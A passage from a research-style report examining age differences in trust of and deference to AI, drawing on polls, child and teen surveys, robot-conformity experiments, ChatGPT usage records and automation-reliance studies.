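Pew Research Center also repeated a question from an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. It asked the identically worded question of its own panel, which it recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses. In that panel, 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

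Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four trap questions, such as whether they had ever visited the International Space Station (10% said they had). The 18% who said yes to at least one question were especially likely to say they were under 30 or Hispanic. Bogus respondents tend to say they belong to these groups, perhaps because researchers are keen to recruit them. Mercer stresses that young and Hispanic people are not themselves careless with surveys.

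Rasmussen Reports' detailed results contain similar warning signs. Support for AI control of policy was 59% among respondents who said they were Hispanic, compared with 33% among white respondents. It was also 59% among those who said they had dated someone from an app in the past year, compared with 33% among those who said they had not. We would expect this if some people were saying yes to everything, though age could explain part of it, since younger adults probably use dating apps more.

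A rough calculation shows how much bogus answers could matter. To lift the Holocaust figure from 3% to 20%, at least 17.5% of the supposed under-30s in that poll must have been bogus, and that assumes every one of them agreed with the statement. Suppose the same share of the Rasmussen poll's under-30s were bogus and all of them backed AI control of policy. Total support in that age group was about 50%, so the support *p* among genuine respondents would be given by

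0.175 × 1 + 0.825 × *p* = 0.50, and so *p* ≈ 0.39.

Bogus answers on that scale would account for about 11 points of young people's support and, if the older group's answers were all genuine, nearly half of the gap between the under-30s and those aged 35 to 39. They would not explain the whole result. Bogus answers distort estimates of rare attitudes most, and willingness to let AI govern may not be rare among young adults who have just read that their politicians are failing.

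### Britain, Japan and an older European survey

Academic surveys with more neutral questions also find younger people more open to AI in government, though they find much lower support at every age. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, analysed a November 2024 online survey of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI over the next few years, "supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", on a scale from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely).

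Delegation was unpopular in both countries. The average score was 1.40 in the UK, where nearly four in five people chose the lowest answer, and 2.21 in Japan. AI that only assists politicians scored higher, at 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. The word "robots" may have put some people off delegation, so these questions could understate support, while the Rasmussen poll's questions could overstate it.

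Older people were less willing to delegate. Holding sex, education, political views, trust and appetite for risk constant, Pickering and colleagues found that support for delegation fell by about 0.01 points for each year of age in both countries. That adds up to half a point between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old. Starting from the national averages, we would expect approximately these scores:

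| | Age 20 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Japan | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Even the 20-year-olds would be below 3, the midpoint of the scale. A Japanese 70-year-old would be more willing to let AI decide than a British 20-year-old, so country matters more than age here, as it did with trust.

The age difference on delegation was about the same size after Pickering and colleagues controlled for whether people feared AI, thought it beneficial or knew how it could help them. Liking AI more therefore doesn't fully explain why younger people are more willing to delegate to it. In the UK, age also had no clear link with support for AI that only helps MPs. These results are evidence for part of the forecast's first claim, that younger people are more ready to defer. But most Britons of all ages chose the lowest answer on delegation, so the difference there probably comes from a fairly small minority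 of young people. Some of that minority may also be bogus respondents, since both surveys used online panels.

Some people preferred AI to politicians for making policy well before chatbots were widely used. In January 2019, the Center for the Governance of Change at Spain's IE University surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reports that a quarter would prefer AI to make policy decisions. That is close to the 27% of 35-to-39-year-olds who supported AI control of policy in the Rasmussen poll, although the questions and countries differ.

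People are much less willing to hand over decisions that affect them directly. Quinnipiac asked whether Americans would take a job in which an AI program supervised them directly, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. Among Gen Z, 18% were willing and 82% were unwilling, compared with 13% and 80% of baby boomers. Quinnipiac also asked how people would want medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 2% of both groups wanted to rely on the AI alone, while more than 80% of both wanted a human involved as well.

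### Wanting rules and accepting AI rule

A person can consistently want both strict rules for AI and government by AI. Rules limit the companies that build AI, while letting AI govern takes power from politicians, and many people distrust both groups.

In American polls, about 78% of Gen Z think the government regulates AI too little, and about 50% of likely voters under 30 support giving AI control of most policy. If these figures are right and describe the same population, at least 28% of young adults must hold both views (78 + 50 − 100). With the corrected figure of 39% in place of 50%, the minimum is 17%.

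IE University's researchers described a "paradox" in their results, because Europeans were disillusioned with governments yet wanted them to deal with the harm technology might do. But the figures do not show that the same people held both views. A quarter of respondents preferred AI to politicians and 70% thought unchecked innovation could do more harm than good. Since these add up to less than 100%, the two groups might not overlap.

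Both Kendal and Diego Rubio, who directed the IE University centre, attribute support for AI rule to disappointment with politicians, but other evidence counts against this explanation. In Japan, Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI take decisions for politicians, while in the UK trust in government made no clear difference. In the Rasmussen poll, 57% of those who strongly approved of President Trump's performance supported AI control of policy, compared with 24% of those who strongly disapproved. Approving of a president is not the same as trusting institutions, and bogus respondents may have affected this comparison too. But if disappointment with those in power were the main cause, we would expect the opposite pattern.

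The two wishes could still conflict in practice. Someone must have the power to write and enforce rules on AI, and a legislature that has handed most of its decisions to an AI system may no longer have that power. Whether it does depends largely on whether people could take the authority back, which neither the Rasmussen question nor the one used in the UK and Japan mentions. Supporters could therefore include both people who imagine a system that parliament can switch off and people who imagine one that replaces parliament.

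## Children and teenagers who grow up with chatbots and companion apps

No adult yet fits the forecast's description of growing up with a chatbot at hand, because even the youngest adults were about 14 when ChatGPT appeared. Evidence about this generation therefore has to come from minors. The youngest fit the description best, since a child who was 9 in 2026 was 5 or 6 when ChatGPT appeared. They are also the hardest to study, because pollsters usually reach them through their parents, who may be sitting beside them as they answer.

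### How early children start

In March 2026, 81% of American 9-to-12-year-olds had used some form of AI and 58% had used a chatbot. These figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), an online survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by a nonprofit that campaigns for safer media for children. Older children used AI more and were readier to turn to it before a person (all figures are percentages):

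| | Ages 9–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used any AI | 81 | 89 | 92 |
| Use AI daily | 17 | 28 | 30 |
| Have used a chatbot | 58 | 71 | 77 |
| Would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork | 14 | 25 | 38 |
| Would ask a chatbot first about their health or body | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| Show at least one sign of dependence (AI users only) | 25 | 28 | 36 |

The signs of dependence were finding it hard to go a month without AI, finding it hard to start or finish homework without it, and sometimes feeling that AI understands them better than most people do. The first is a weak sign, because plenty of adults would find it hard to go a month without a phone.

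The popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a Common Sense Media survey in which 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. Only 15% of users aged 9 to 12 and 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot". This was the widest gap between use and enjoyment for any screen medium in the survey.

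In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom found in 2023 that 79% of online 13-to-17-year-olds had already used generative AI. In a Vodafone poll covered in The Independent's *Third of children who use AI chatbots*, 81% of those aged 11 to 16 used chatbots. But having used AI doesn't mean using it every day. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the US, Canada and the UK, only 20% used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

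Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika let users talk to a character, and people may give more weight to advice from something that feels like a friend than to a search result. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025). Of these, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

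The 72% is probably too high. According to Education Week (2025), Robb wonders whether some teenagers confused companions with ordinary chatbots, and the survey's definition let them count ChatGPT if they used it as a companion. Only 33% said they used companions for social purposes such as practising conversation, emotional support, role-play or friendship. A few months later, Pew Research Center asked 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 about specific uses, and 16% said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). So somewhere between an eighth and a third of American teenagers have used AI as company in some sense.

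### What they say about trust

In Robb and Mann's survey of American teenagers, 50% trusted information or advice from AI companions a little or not at all, 27% trusted it somewhat, and 23% trusted it "quite a bit" or "completely". These figures include the 28% who had never used a companion, who presumably lowered the overall level of trust.

Younger teenagers were more trusting, at 27% of those aged 13 and 14 compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Robb and Mann call the difference significant, but it is close to the threshold. If the younger group made up two-fifths of the sample, the margin of error on the 7-point gap was at least 5 points. Still, use rises with age, so if trust simply built up with practice, we would expect the older teenagers to be more trusting.

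Age made no clear difference in a smaller Chinese study. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, analysed questionnaires from 152 chatbot users at one junior high school and two high schools in Shanghai, with an average age of about 16. Boys trusted chatbots more than girls did. Pupils who scored higher on AI literacy were no less trusting, which is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that lessons about AI will make children warier. (The literacy test relied on the pupils' own ratings, though, and interviews suggested that they overrated themselves.)

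Qiu and colleagues also interviewed 15 of the pupils and concluded that teenagers trust AI a good deal. The 12-item questionnaire doesn't really support this, since the average score was 36.2 on a scale from 12 to 60, where the midpoint is 36. One interviewee did clearly defer to AI. The 16-year-old girl said that if she was unsure of a question and chose B, and the chatbot's answer was D, she would definitely believe the chatbot. She had been using chatbots for less than a month, so growing up with them can't explain her deference. It also wasn't obviously a mistake, since she was unsure and the chatbot may well have been better at the subject.

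Fourteen of the 15 interviewees had received bad answers from chatbots, including invented references for an essay, and most kept using chatbots afterwards. Whether that is over-reliance depends on what they did with later answers, which interviews can't show.

*Me, myself & AI* (2025), by the online child safety nonprofit Internet Matters, draws on a British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, according to Futurism. Among those who had used chatbots, 40% had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, and 58% thought using one was better than searching for themselves. Among children the report classed as vulnerable, 50% had no concerns about following the advice. But only about a quarter of the users had ever asked a chatbot for advice, so most were answering that question without having done so. Having no concerns about advice is also weaker than trusting it.

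*Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 77% of more than 6,000 British teenagers said they ask themselves, at least often, how trustworthy online material is. This figure deserves little weight because Google sells AI products and ran the survey itself, the question covers everything online, not just AI, and teenagers know adults want them to say they check.

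When Common Sense Media asked American children whether AI can distinguish truth from falsehood, 42% said yes and 35% said no. It counted "no" as the correct answer. Children who claimed to know a lot about AI were only slightly more likely to answer correctly, at 37%. The marking is debatable, because current chatbots often can tell a true statement from a false one, and a child who said yes may have been speaking from experience. The survey didn't ask adults the same question, so it can't show whether children are more mistaken than their parents.

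Teenagers do not think AI is better than people at most tasks. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 47% thought it would do worse than a professional at hiring, and 15% thought it would do better. For medical diagnosis, the figures were 38% and 22%. Teaching a skill was the only one of the six tasks where more teenagers expected AI to do better (34%) than worse (26%).

Teenagers are much less gloomy about AI than young adults. Asked about its impact on society over the next 20 years, 26% of the teenagers Pew surveyed expected it to be negative and 31% positive. Among adults under 30 in Pew's February 2026 survey, the figures were 48% and 14%. This 22-point difference in pessimism is larger than the one between young and old adults. Part of it may be due to timing, since Pew surveyed the teenagers four or five months earlier, and part to the fact that few 15-year-olds are looking for a job.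 Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that today's teenagers will become as wary as today's young adults.

Some teenagers already worry about what the forecast predicts. Of the 26% who expected AI to have a negative impact on society, 34% gave over-reliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity as a reason, more than mentioned jobs. These teenagers, about 9% of the total, volunteered the concern in their own words.

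### Whom children would ask first

Few children would take a serious personal matter to AI before a person. Common Sense Media asked whom they would choose to ask first, and they answered as follows (in percentages, leaving out "someone else" and "no one"):

| | A trusted adult | A friend | An AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 58 | 15 | 23 |
| Health or body | 73 | 8 | 12 |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56 | 32 | 5 |
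| Decisions about the future | 75 | 14 | 5 |

Sam Altman's remark about young people and life decisions therefore seems half right. Among AI users aged 16 and 17, 64% had asked AI for advice on decisions about their future or goals. But they may still have consulted a parent first, and perhaps given that parent the final say. Most children who use AI also agreed that they usually try to solve a question themselves before asking it, including 77% of all users and 65% of daily users.

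Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would talk to a chatbot first about their feelings, compared with 2% of the happiest children. The Gallup survey also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. Gault notes that the survey can't show whether loneliness leads them to use AI or AI makes them lonelier.

An experiment with students suggests a similar link between turning to AI and having few people to trust. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) described 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. For each one, students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide. They chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28% of the time. Students with less trust in adults, peers and priests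 were more likely to choose the chatbot, a pattern the researchers call "deferred trust".

The participants were 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university, with an average age of 19, so they first encountered chatbots in their mid to late teens at the earliest. The 28% also depends on which situations were included. The students mostly chose AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones, so a list with more questions about dates and inventions would have given AI a higher score. Some of the patterns are likely to be flukes, because the sample was small and there was a separate statistical model for each guide in each situation.

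The study does illustrate that students can rely more on a source they trust less. On average they rated their trust in AI at 3.2 and in their peers at 3.6, but they chose AI more often than a peer.

### Experiments with robots and voice assistants

The selective-trust task, a method from developmental psychology, comes closer than any survey can to showing whether a child would give up a right answer because a machine gave a wrong one. A child watches two informants name familiar objects, such as a ball and a cup. One names them correctly, and the other calls the ball a shoe. The informants then give different names for an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child which name is correct. A child who sides with the previously accurate informant is keeping track of accuracy, while one who sides with the other is going by something else, perhaps that informant's looks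 or familiarity.

Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, ran this task by showing 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a human. The children tended to believe whichever had been right before. When both had been right, they tended to favor the robot.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite several other experiments as showing that young children prefer a human informant to a robot, even when the human has been inaccurate. The results may depend on the children's ages and the robot's appearance. Small children do not reliably believe machines over people, and in Stower and colleagues' experiment they noticed when a machine was wrong.

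Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), as Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas summarise them, found that older children increasingly trusted a voice assistant for facts and a person for personal information. The American children above divide their questions between chatbots and adults in roughly the same way, and the division is sensible. But in the voice assistant study, children's preferences were unrelated to what they thought each informant could know, so the children may have formed them by custom more than by reasoning.

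The selective-trust task is a limited guide to how children come to trust chatbots. In the task, children can catch a mistake about a ball because they already know what a ball is. But children ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they miss most of its errors and it seems more accurate than it is. A child who is excellent at tracking accuracy in the laboratory could still come to trust a chatbot too much at home.

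The best-known evidence that children defer to machines comes from *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), which adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiment. Participants have the easy task of saying which of three lines is the same length as another, but before they answer, they hear the rest of the group agree on a wrong answer. In the new version, the rest of the group was sometimes three small humanoid robots. Adults sometimes conformed to a group of people but did not conform to the robots. Children aged 7 to 9 did, getting 87% of the answers right when alone and 75% with the robots. When they answered wrongly with the robots present, 74% of their answers matched the robots'.

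The effect is real but modest, since the children still got three-quarters of the answers right. It also has more to do with social pressure than with trust. A child can see which line matches and still give a different answer to avoid standing out. A child alone with a chatbot on a phone probably feels much less of that pressure than one sitting at a table with three robots.

Adults also follow robots when the answer isn't obvious. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons and colleagues (2018) had 30 adults play a game with three robots in which no answer was objectively correct. Those who saw the robots' choices switched to match them 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who didn't. Many stopped following the robots after they made a bad choice. The adults in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment may therefore have resisted because they could judge the lines by eye. People seldom consult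 a chatbot about something they can see for themselves.

All these robots followed a script. A language model can give reasons, respond to objections and adapt to the child, and it is usually right. Chatbots may therefore not influence children the way the robots did, and children may not be as alert to a chatbot's mistakes as they were to a robot's.

### A phase or a habit

If children defer to AI more than adults do, this could be an age effect, meaning that they defer more to everyone, including teachers and older siblings, and grow out of it. It could also be the cohort effect that the forecast depends on, meaning that the habits they form with chatbots last. The theory that attitudes form in youth and then settle would predict a cohort effect.

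Vollmer and colleagues' result points to an age effect. The children were born around 2009 and, like the adults, had not grown up with talking machines, so their readiness to go along with robots must have come from being 7 to 9 years old. If they were retested now, in their mid to late teens, and resisted as the adults did, that would be good evidence that children outgrow this kind of deference, at least when they acquired it without AI. Older teenagers' lower trust in companions also fits an age effect. But the share who would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork rises with age, though that may have more to do with harder homework than with deference.

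Repeating Robb and Mann's survey in the spring of 2028 would be a cheap first check. Their 13- and 14-year-olds, 27% of whom trusted companions' advice, will then be 16 and 17. If close to 20% of 16- and 17-year-olds trust that advice in 2028, the younger teenagers have probably grown more sceptical with age. If the share is still near 27%, they have probably kept their trust, unless teenagers of every age have become more trusting. Surveying a new group of 13- and 14-year-olds would show whether that had happened.

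Answering this properly would require a study that follows the same children into their twenties. It would have to start by about age 8, because more than a third of 9-year-olds have already used a chatbot. Researchers would have to ask the children whether they trust AI and also test what they do when it is wrong. They would have to give the children the same wrong advice from a person, to separate deference to AI from deference in general. They would also need to recruit a new group of children every few years, so that they could compare 15-year-olds born at different times.

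A study that followed children into adulthood would need many participants. If, at age 25, 40% of people who had used chatbots heavily as children followed a piece of wrong advice, compared with 33% of light users, researchers would need about 740 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 40% of the children dropped out before then, the study would have to recruit about 2,500 in total.

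The harder problem is finding comparable groups. Three-quarters of American children have used the AI summaries in search results, so hardly any will grow up without AI. Heavy and light users also differ from the start. In Common Sense Media's survey, 56% of children who struggled to stay focused on schoolwork used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 45% of the rest. If the heavy users turned out more deferential at 25, it might be because they had found school difficult. School bans on AI could help if some districts adopt them and similar districts nearby do not.

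None of the surveys above follows the same children over time. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its AI survey with new children each time, which will allow comparisons between 15-year-olds in different years but won't show how any one child changes. Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* interviews the same children every year, but it follows only about twenty, and interviews can't measure how often they follow a chatbot that is wrong.

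## What people of different ages use AI for

Americans in their thirties and forties use chatbots about as much as adults under 30 do, and use falls off only after 50. In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked how often people use chatbots and what for (all figures are percentages):

| | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
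| Use one daily | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| To search for information | 54 | 53 | 37 | 20 |
| For tasks at work (employed adults only) | 41 | 43 | 29 | 18 |
| For medical advice | 27 | 25 | 17 | 11 |
| For emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| For companionship | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Ever read AI summaries in search results | 72 | 68 | 59 | 38 |

Adults aged 30 to 49 are at least as likely as younger adults to use chatbots daily, though even the youngest of them were about 26 when ChatGPT appeared. People can evidently pick up the habit in middle age, perhaps because their jobs encourage it.

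Emotional use, by contrast, falls steadily with age among adults, but teenagers report less of it than the youngest adults do. In McClain and colleagues' survey a few months earlier, 12% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, which is closer to the figure for people in their thirties and forties than to the 20% for adults under 30.

Much of the age gap in the table exists because fewer older people use chatbots at all. Dividing each figure by the share who ever use a chatbot gives the approximate percentage of users who turn to one for each purpose:

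| | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 41 | 41 | 40 | 48 |
| News | 23 | 28 | 31 | 35 |
| Emotional support or advice | 30 | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| Companionship | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

A 70-year-old who uses a chatbot is therefore at least as likely as a 25-year-old to ask it about their health. The 48% figure for users 65 and over may be a little high by chance. If people that age made up a quarter of the sample, only about 300 of them used chatbots, and the margin of error is at least 6 points. The gap in emotional support is too large to be due to chance. If more older people start using chatbots and use them as current older users do, the gap in medical use should mostly close, while the gap in emotional support should shrink but remain.

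Older people also encounter AI answers without looking for them. Among people 65 and over, 38% read the AI summaries at the top of search results and only 23% use chatbots, so at least 15% read the summaries but don't use chatbots. Some of them may not consider themselves AI users.

### Records of ChatGPT use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included OpenAI staff, uses OpenAI's records, so it doesn't rely on people to remember and accurately report what they do. A language model sorted about a million messages by topic without any person reading them. Among adults who had told OpenAI their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages. David Deming, a Harvard economist on the team, says in Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025) that the scale "suggests this generation will be truly AI native".

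The 46% is a share of messages, so a minority of very heavy users could account for much of it. It also depends on who states their age. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a post on an economics blog, raises the possibility that younger users are more willing to do so. This could matter a good deal. Suppose young adults really sent 35% of messages, and that 60% of their messages came from accounts with a stated age, compared with 38% for everyone else. Their recorded share would be

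(0.35 × 0.60) ÷ (0.35 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.38) ≈ 46%.

OpenAI has since begun to publish regular figures by age. Thrive Agency (2026), a marketing firm, reproduces them as follows (percentages of all messages from adults who stated their age):

| Age | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 36.1 | 30.3 |
| 25–34 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| 35–44 | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| 45–54 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 55–64 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
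| 65+ | 1.9 | 2.4 |

These age bands differ from those in the earlier study, so the 46% is not the start of the same trend. Within this series, the share of people aged 35 and over rose 6.5 points in eleven months. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a similar shift up to mid-2026. The older group's share rose in nearly every country, and by more than 10 points in France and Czechia. The number of messages from every age group, including young adults, grew in the first quarter of 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

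The records in OpenAI (2026) also exclude users who say they are under 18, the group that matters most to the forecast, and anyone who has opted out of letting the company train on their data.

Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships and personal reflection, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of the study by Chatterji and colleagues. This is compatible with a fifth of young Americans using chatbots for emotional support, because someone who asked for comfort once counts in a survey but adds almost nothing to the message total.

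The records are harder to reconcile with the survey on age. In March 2026, people 65 and over sent 2.7% of the messages that OpenAI classes as self-expression, slightly more than their 2.4% share of all messages. People aged 18 to 24 sent 29.6% of self-expression messages and 30.3% of all messages. If emotional use fell as steeply with age as in the American survey, we would expect the older group's share of self-expression messages to be well below its share of all messages. But self-expression also includes small talk and role-play, and the records cover users worldwide. A few older people who send many personal messages could also offset the many who send none.

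### Sam Altman on the generations

Sam Altman described much sharper differences in the talk where he made his remark about young people and life decisions (transcript in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, 2025). He said that older people use ChatGPT as a replacement for Google, people in their twenties and thirties use it as a life adviser, and college students use it as an operating system. By this he meant that students connect it to their files and keep complex prompts ready to paste in. He called the summary a "gross oversimplification".

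Altman and his host, the venture capital firm Sequoia, both had an interest in OpenAI's success. Fortune reports that Sequoia first invested in the company in 2021. Earlier in the same talk, Altman said OpenAI wanted to be people's "core AI subscription", and a generation that runs its life through ChatGPT would help it achieve that. He may have been drawing on internal data, but he cited none.

The published records allow a rough check. To find how much of an age group's use goes on a topic, multiply the topic's share of all messages by the group's share of messages on that topic, then divide by the group's share of all messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that seeking information made up about 24% of messages in mid-2025 and practical guidance about 29%. Combining these with the March 2026 age figures gives

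- seeking information, 65 and over: 24% × 2.8 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 28%
- seeking information, 18 to 24: 24% × 28.9 ÷ 30.3 ≈ 23%
- practical guidance, 65 and over: 29% × 2.3 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 28%
- practical guidance, 18 to 24: 29% × 32.5 ÷ 30.3 ≈ 31%

Altman is right that older users treat ChatGPT more like a search engine and younger users ask it for more guidance, but the differences are small, at 5 points and 3 points respectively. The practical guidance category includes tutoring and workout plans, so the extra guidance young people ask for may be mostly help with homework.

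Altman also compared the divide to the arrival of smartphones, which children could use at once while older people took about three years to learn the basics. "And then, of course, people integrate," he added. If chatbots follow the same course, the gap he described will be temporary, but the forecast depends on a lasting gap.

### Relying on a chatbot without trusting it

Students may rely on a chatbot they don't trust because it is easier to approach than a person. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, aged 18 to 32, as they compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. Some explanations contained deliberate errors, and some were mislabeled, so a student might think a human explanation came from AI.

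The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but went to AI more often. They worried about looking foolish in front of a teaching assistant, whereas they could use AI at any hour without being judged. One student who called AI "terrible at math" still used it when stuck at two in the morning. Another said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

The interviews covered eight students from one field, with no older comparison group, so they can't show how common this is or whether it is specific to the young. They do suggest that making students more sceptical of AI might not reduce their use of it if embarrassment keeps them from asking people. Part of the pattern could also be an age effect, since students are at a stage of life when the experts they might ask are often the people who grade them.

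Older users may rely on AI without trusting it too. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, surveyed 1,343 people in the US and six European countries who had used AI chatbots for emotional support. They asked how human-like the chatbot seemed, how private it felt, how much people trusted it, what benefits they saw in it and how often they used it. They then estimated how strongly these answers were linked in each of three age groups:

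| Link | Ages 18–34 | 35–44 | 45+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human-likeness to trust | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| From privacy to trust | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| From trust to frequency of use | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| From perceived benefits to frequency of use | 0.74 | 0.35 | 1.18 |

After accounting for the other factors in the statistical model, people under 45 who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted it more. Among those 45 and over, that link was too weak to distinguish from zero, and so was the link between trusting the chatbot and using it often. The older users who used it most were those who saw practical benefits, such as having someone to talk to at any hour.

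Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that younger users need to trust a chatbot before they will confide in it, while older ones do not. As with Zou's survey, though, the reverse is possible, and frequent use could lead younger people to trust the chatbot. The oldest group starts at 45, and only 71 respondents were 65 or over. Respondents came from an online panel that probably leans towards keen users. Among American respondents, 31.5% had used AI for emotional support, a higher share than in any age group in the Pew Research Center survey, although the study defined emotional support broadly, to include managing stress and personal reflection.

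If the finding holds up, a warm and chatty manner would raise trust mainly among people under 45. What they grew up with may not be the reason, since the link between manner and trust was, if anything, strongest at ages 35 to 44. *Personality over Precision* (2025), a study of people who use ChatGPT to look things up, reports a similar pattern. Adults over 55 used ChatGPT less than those aged 18 to 30, but trust was highest among people between 30 and 40, who also saw ChatGPT as more human-like than other age groups did.

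### Heavy use and critical thinking

For *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more often had lower critical-thinking scores. The youngest participants, aged 17 to 25, depended on AI more than older people did and scored lower. In his statistical analysis, Gerlich linked AI use to lower scores through *cognitive offloading*, which means handing mental work such as remembering or problem-solving to a tool.

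We would expect this if growing up with AI weakened people's judgement, but also if AI did no harm. People who find it hard to weigh up an argument have more reason to ask a machine to do it for them, so poor judgement could lead to heavy use. The analysis of offloading doesn't show which came first, because Gerlich measured everything at about the same time and had to assume the order.

Age could also produce the correlation by itself. Suppose that 20-year-olds average ten uses of AI a week and a score of 60, while 50-year-olds average two uses and a score of 70, and that within each age group heavy and light users score the same. When the two groups are pooled, heavy users will score lower, although AI has affected nobody's score. The 20-year-olds may score lower because many are still in education. Gerlich found that people with more education had higher scores regardless of how much they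 used AI.

To show that AI use lowers scores, researchers would have to assign people at random to use AI more or less, or at least test the same people before and after they started using it. They would also need scores from people who were 20 before chatbots existed to show that AI use has harmed a generation.

### From use to acceptance

Usage data are good evidence of exposure and habit. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at first and have tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI does not break these figures down by age. If older users follow the same pattern, some of today's age gap in usage may exist only because they started later.

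Regular chatbot use could make people better at spotting errors or less inclined to look for them. Among chatbot users in the Pew Research Center survey, about 47% of those under 30 were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, compared with about 26% of those 65 and over. The survey didn't test how well the confident users caught mistakes.

OpenAI's records also can't show whether people check an answer before acting on it. If two women each ask about a decongestant and get the same wrong answer, the records include one message from each, even if one checks the leaflet and the other takes the pill without checking.

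## Experiments with alarms and automated aids in younger and older adults

For more than twenty years, some psychologists have compared younger and older adults by recording whether they check a machine's output before acting on it. The machines were much simpler than chatbots. A typical one watches for a single kind of danger, such as a weapon in a suitcase, and either raises an alarm or stays silent. Participants can often check it in a second or two, and some experimenters tell them immediately when they make a mistake. A chatbot answers almost any question and gives reasons, its answers can take much longer to check, and users may never find out that one was wrong. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, warn that earlier findings on automation may not apply to consumer technology.

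### Alarms and silence

An imperfect aid can raise a *false alarm* by warning of a danger that isn't there, or *miss* a real danger by staying silent. *Compliance* means acting on an alarm. Some alarm researchers use *reliance* narrowly to mean doing nothing while the machine is silent, which is more clearly called "reliance on silence". The woman with a cold complies if the chatbot warns her about the decongestant and she puts it back in the box. She relies on silence if the reply mentions no danger and she takes the pill.

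Whether someone complies too much depends on how often the alarms are right. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) tested people who had an automated aid for screening simulated X-ray images of luggage. The aid flagged 90% of the bags that held a weapon or other target (a hit rate of 0.90) and 25% of the harmless bags (a false-alarm rate of 0.25).

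These figures make the aid sound better than it would be at an airport. Suppose that 10 bags in every 100 hold a weapon. (This is an assumption, and at a real airport the number would be far lower.) Then the aid

- flags 0.90 × 10 = 9 bags with a weapon
- flags 0.25 × 90 = 22.5 harmless bags
- is right in 9 ÷ 31.5 ≈ 29% of its alarms
- stays silent on 68.5 bags, only one of which holds a weapon

It is reasonable for a screener to overrule many of these alarms after a second look. Relying on the aid when it gives no alarm is safer, since it is right more than 98% of those times, though even one missed weapon may be too many. If half the bags held weapons, 78% of the alarms would be right, and overruling many of them would be a mistake.

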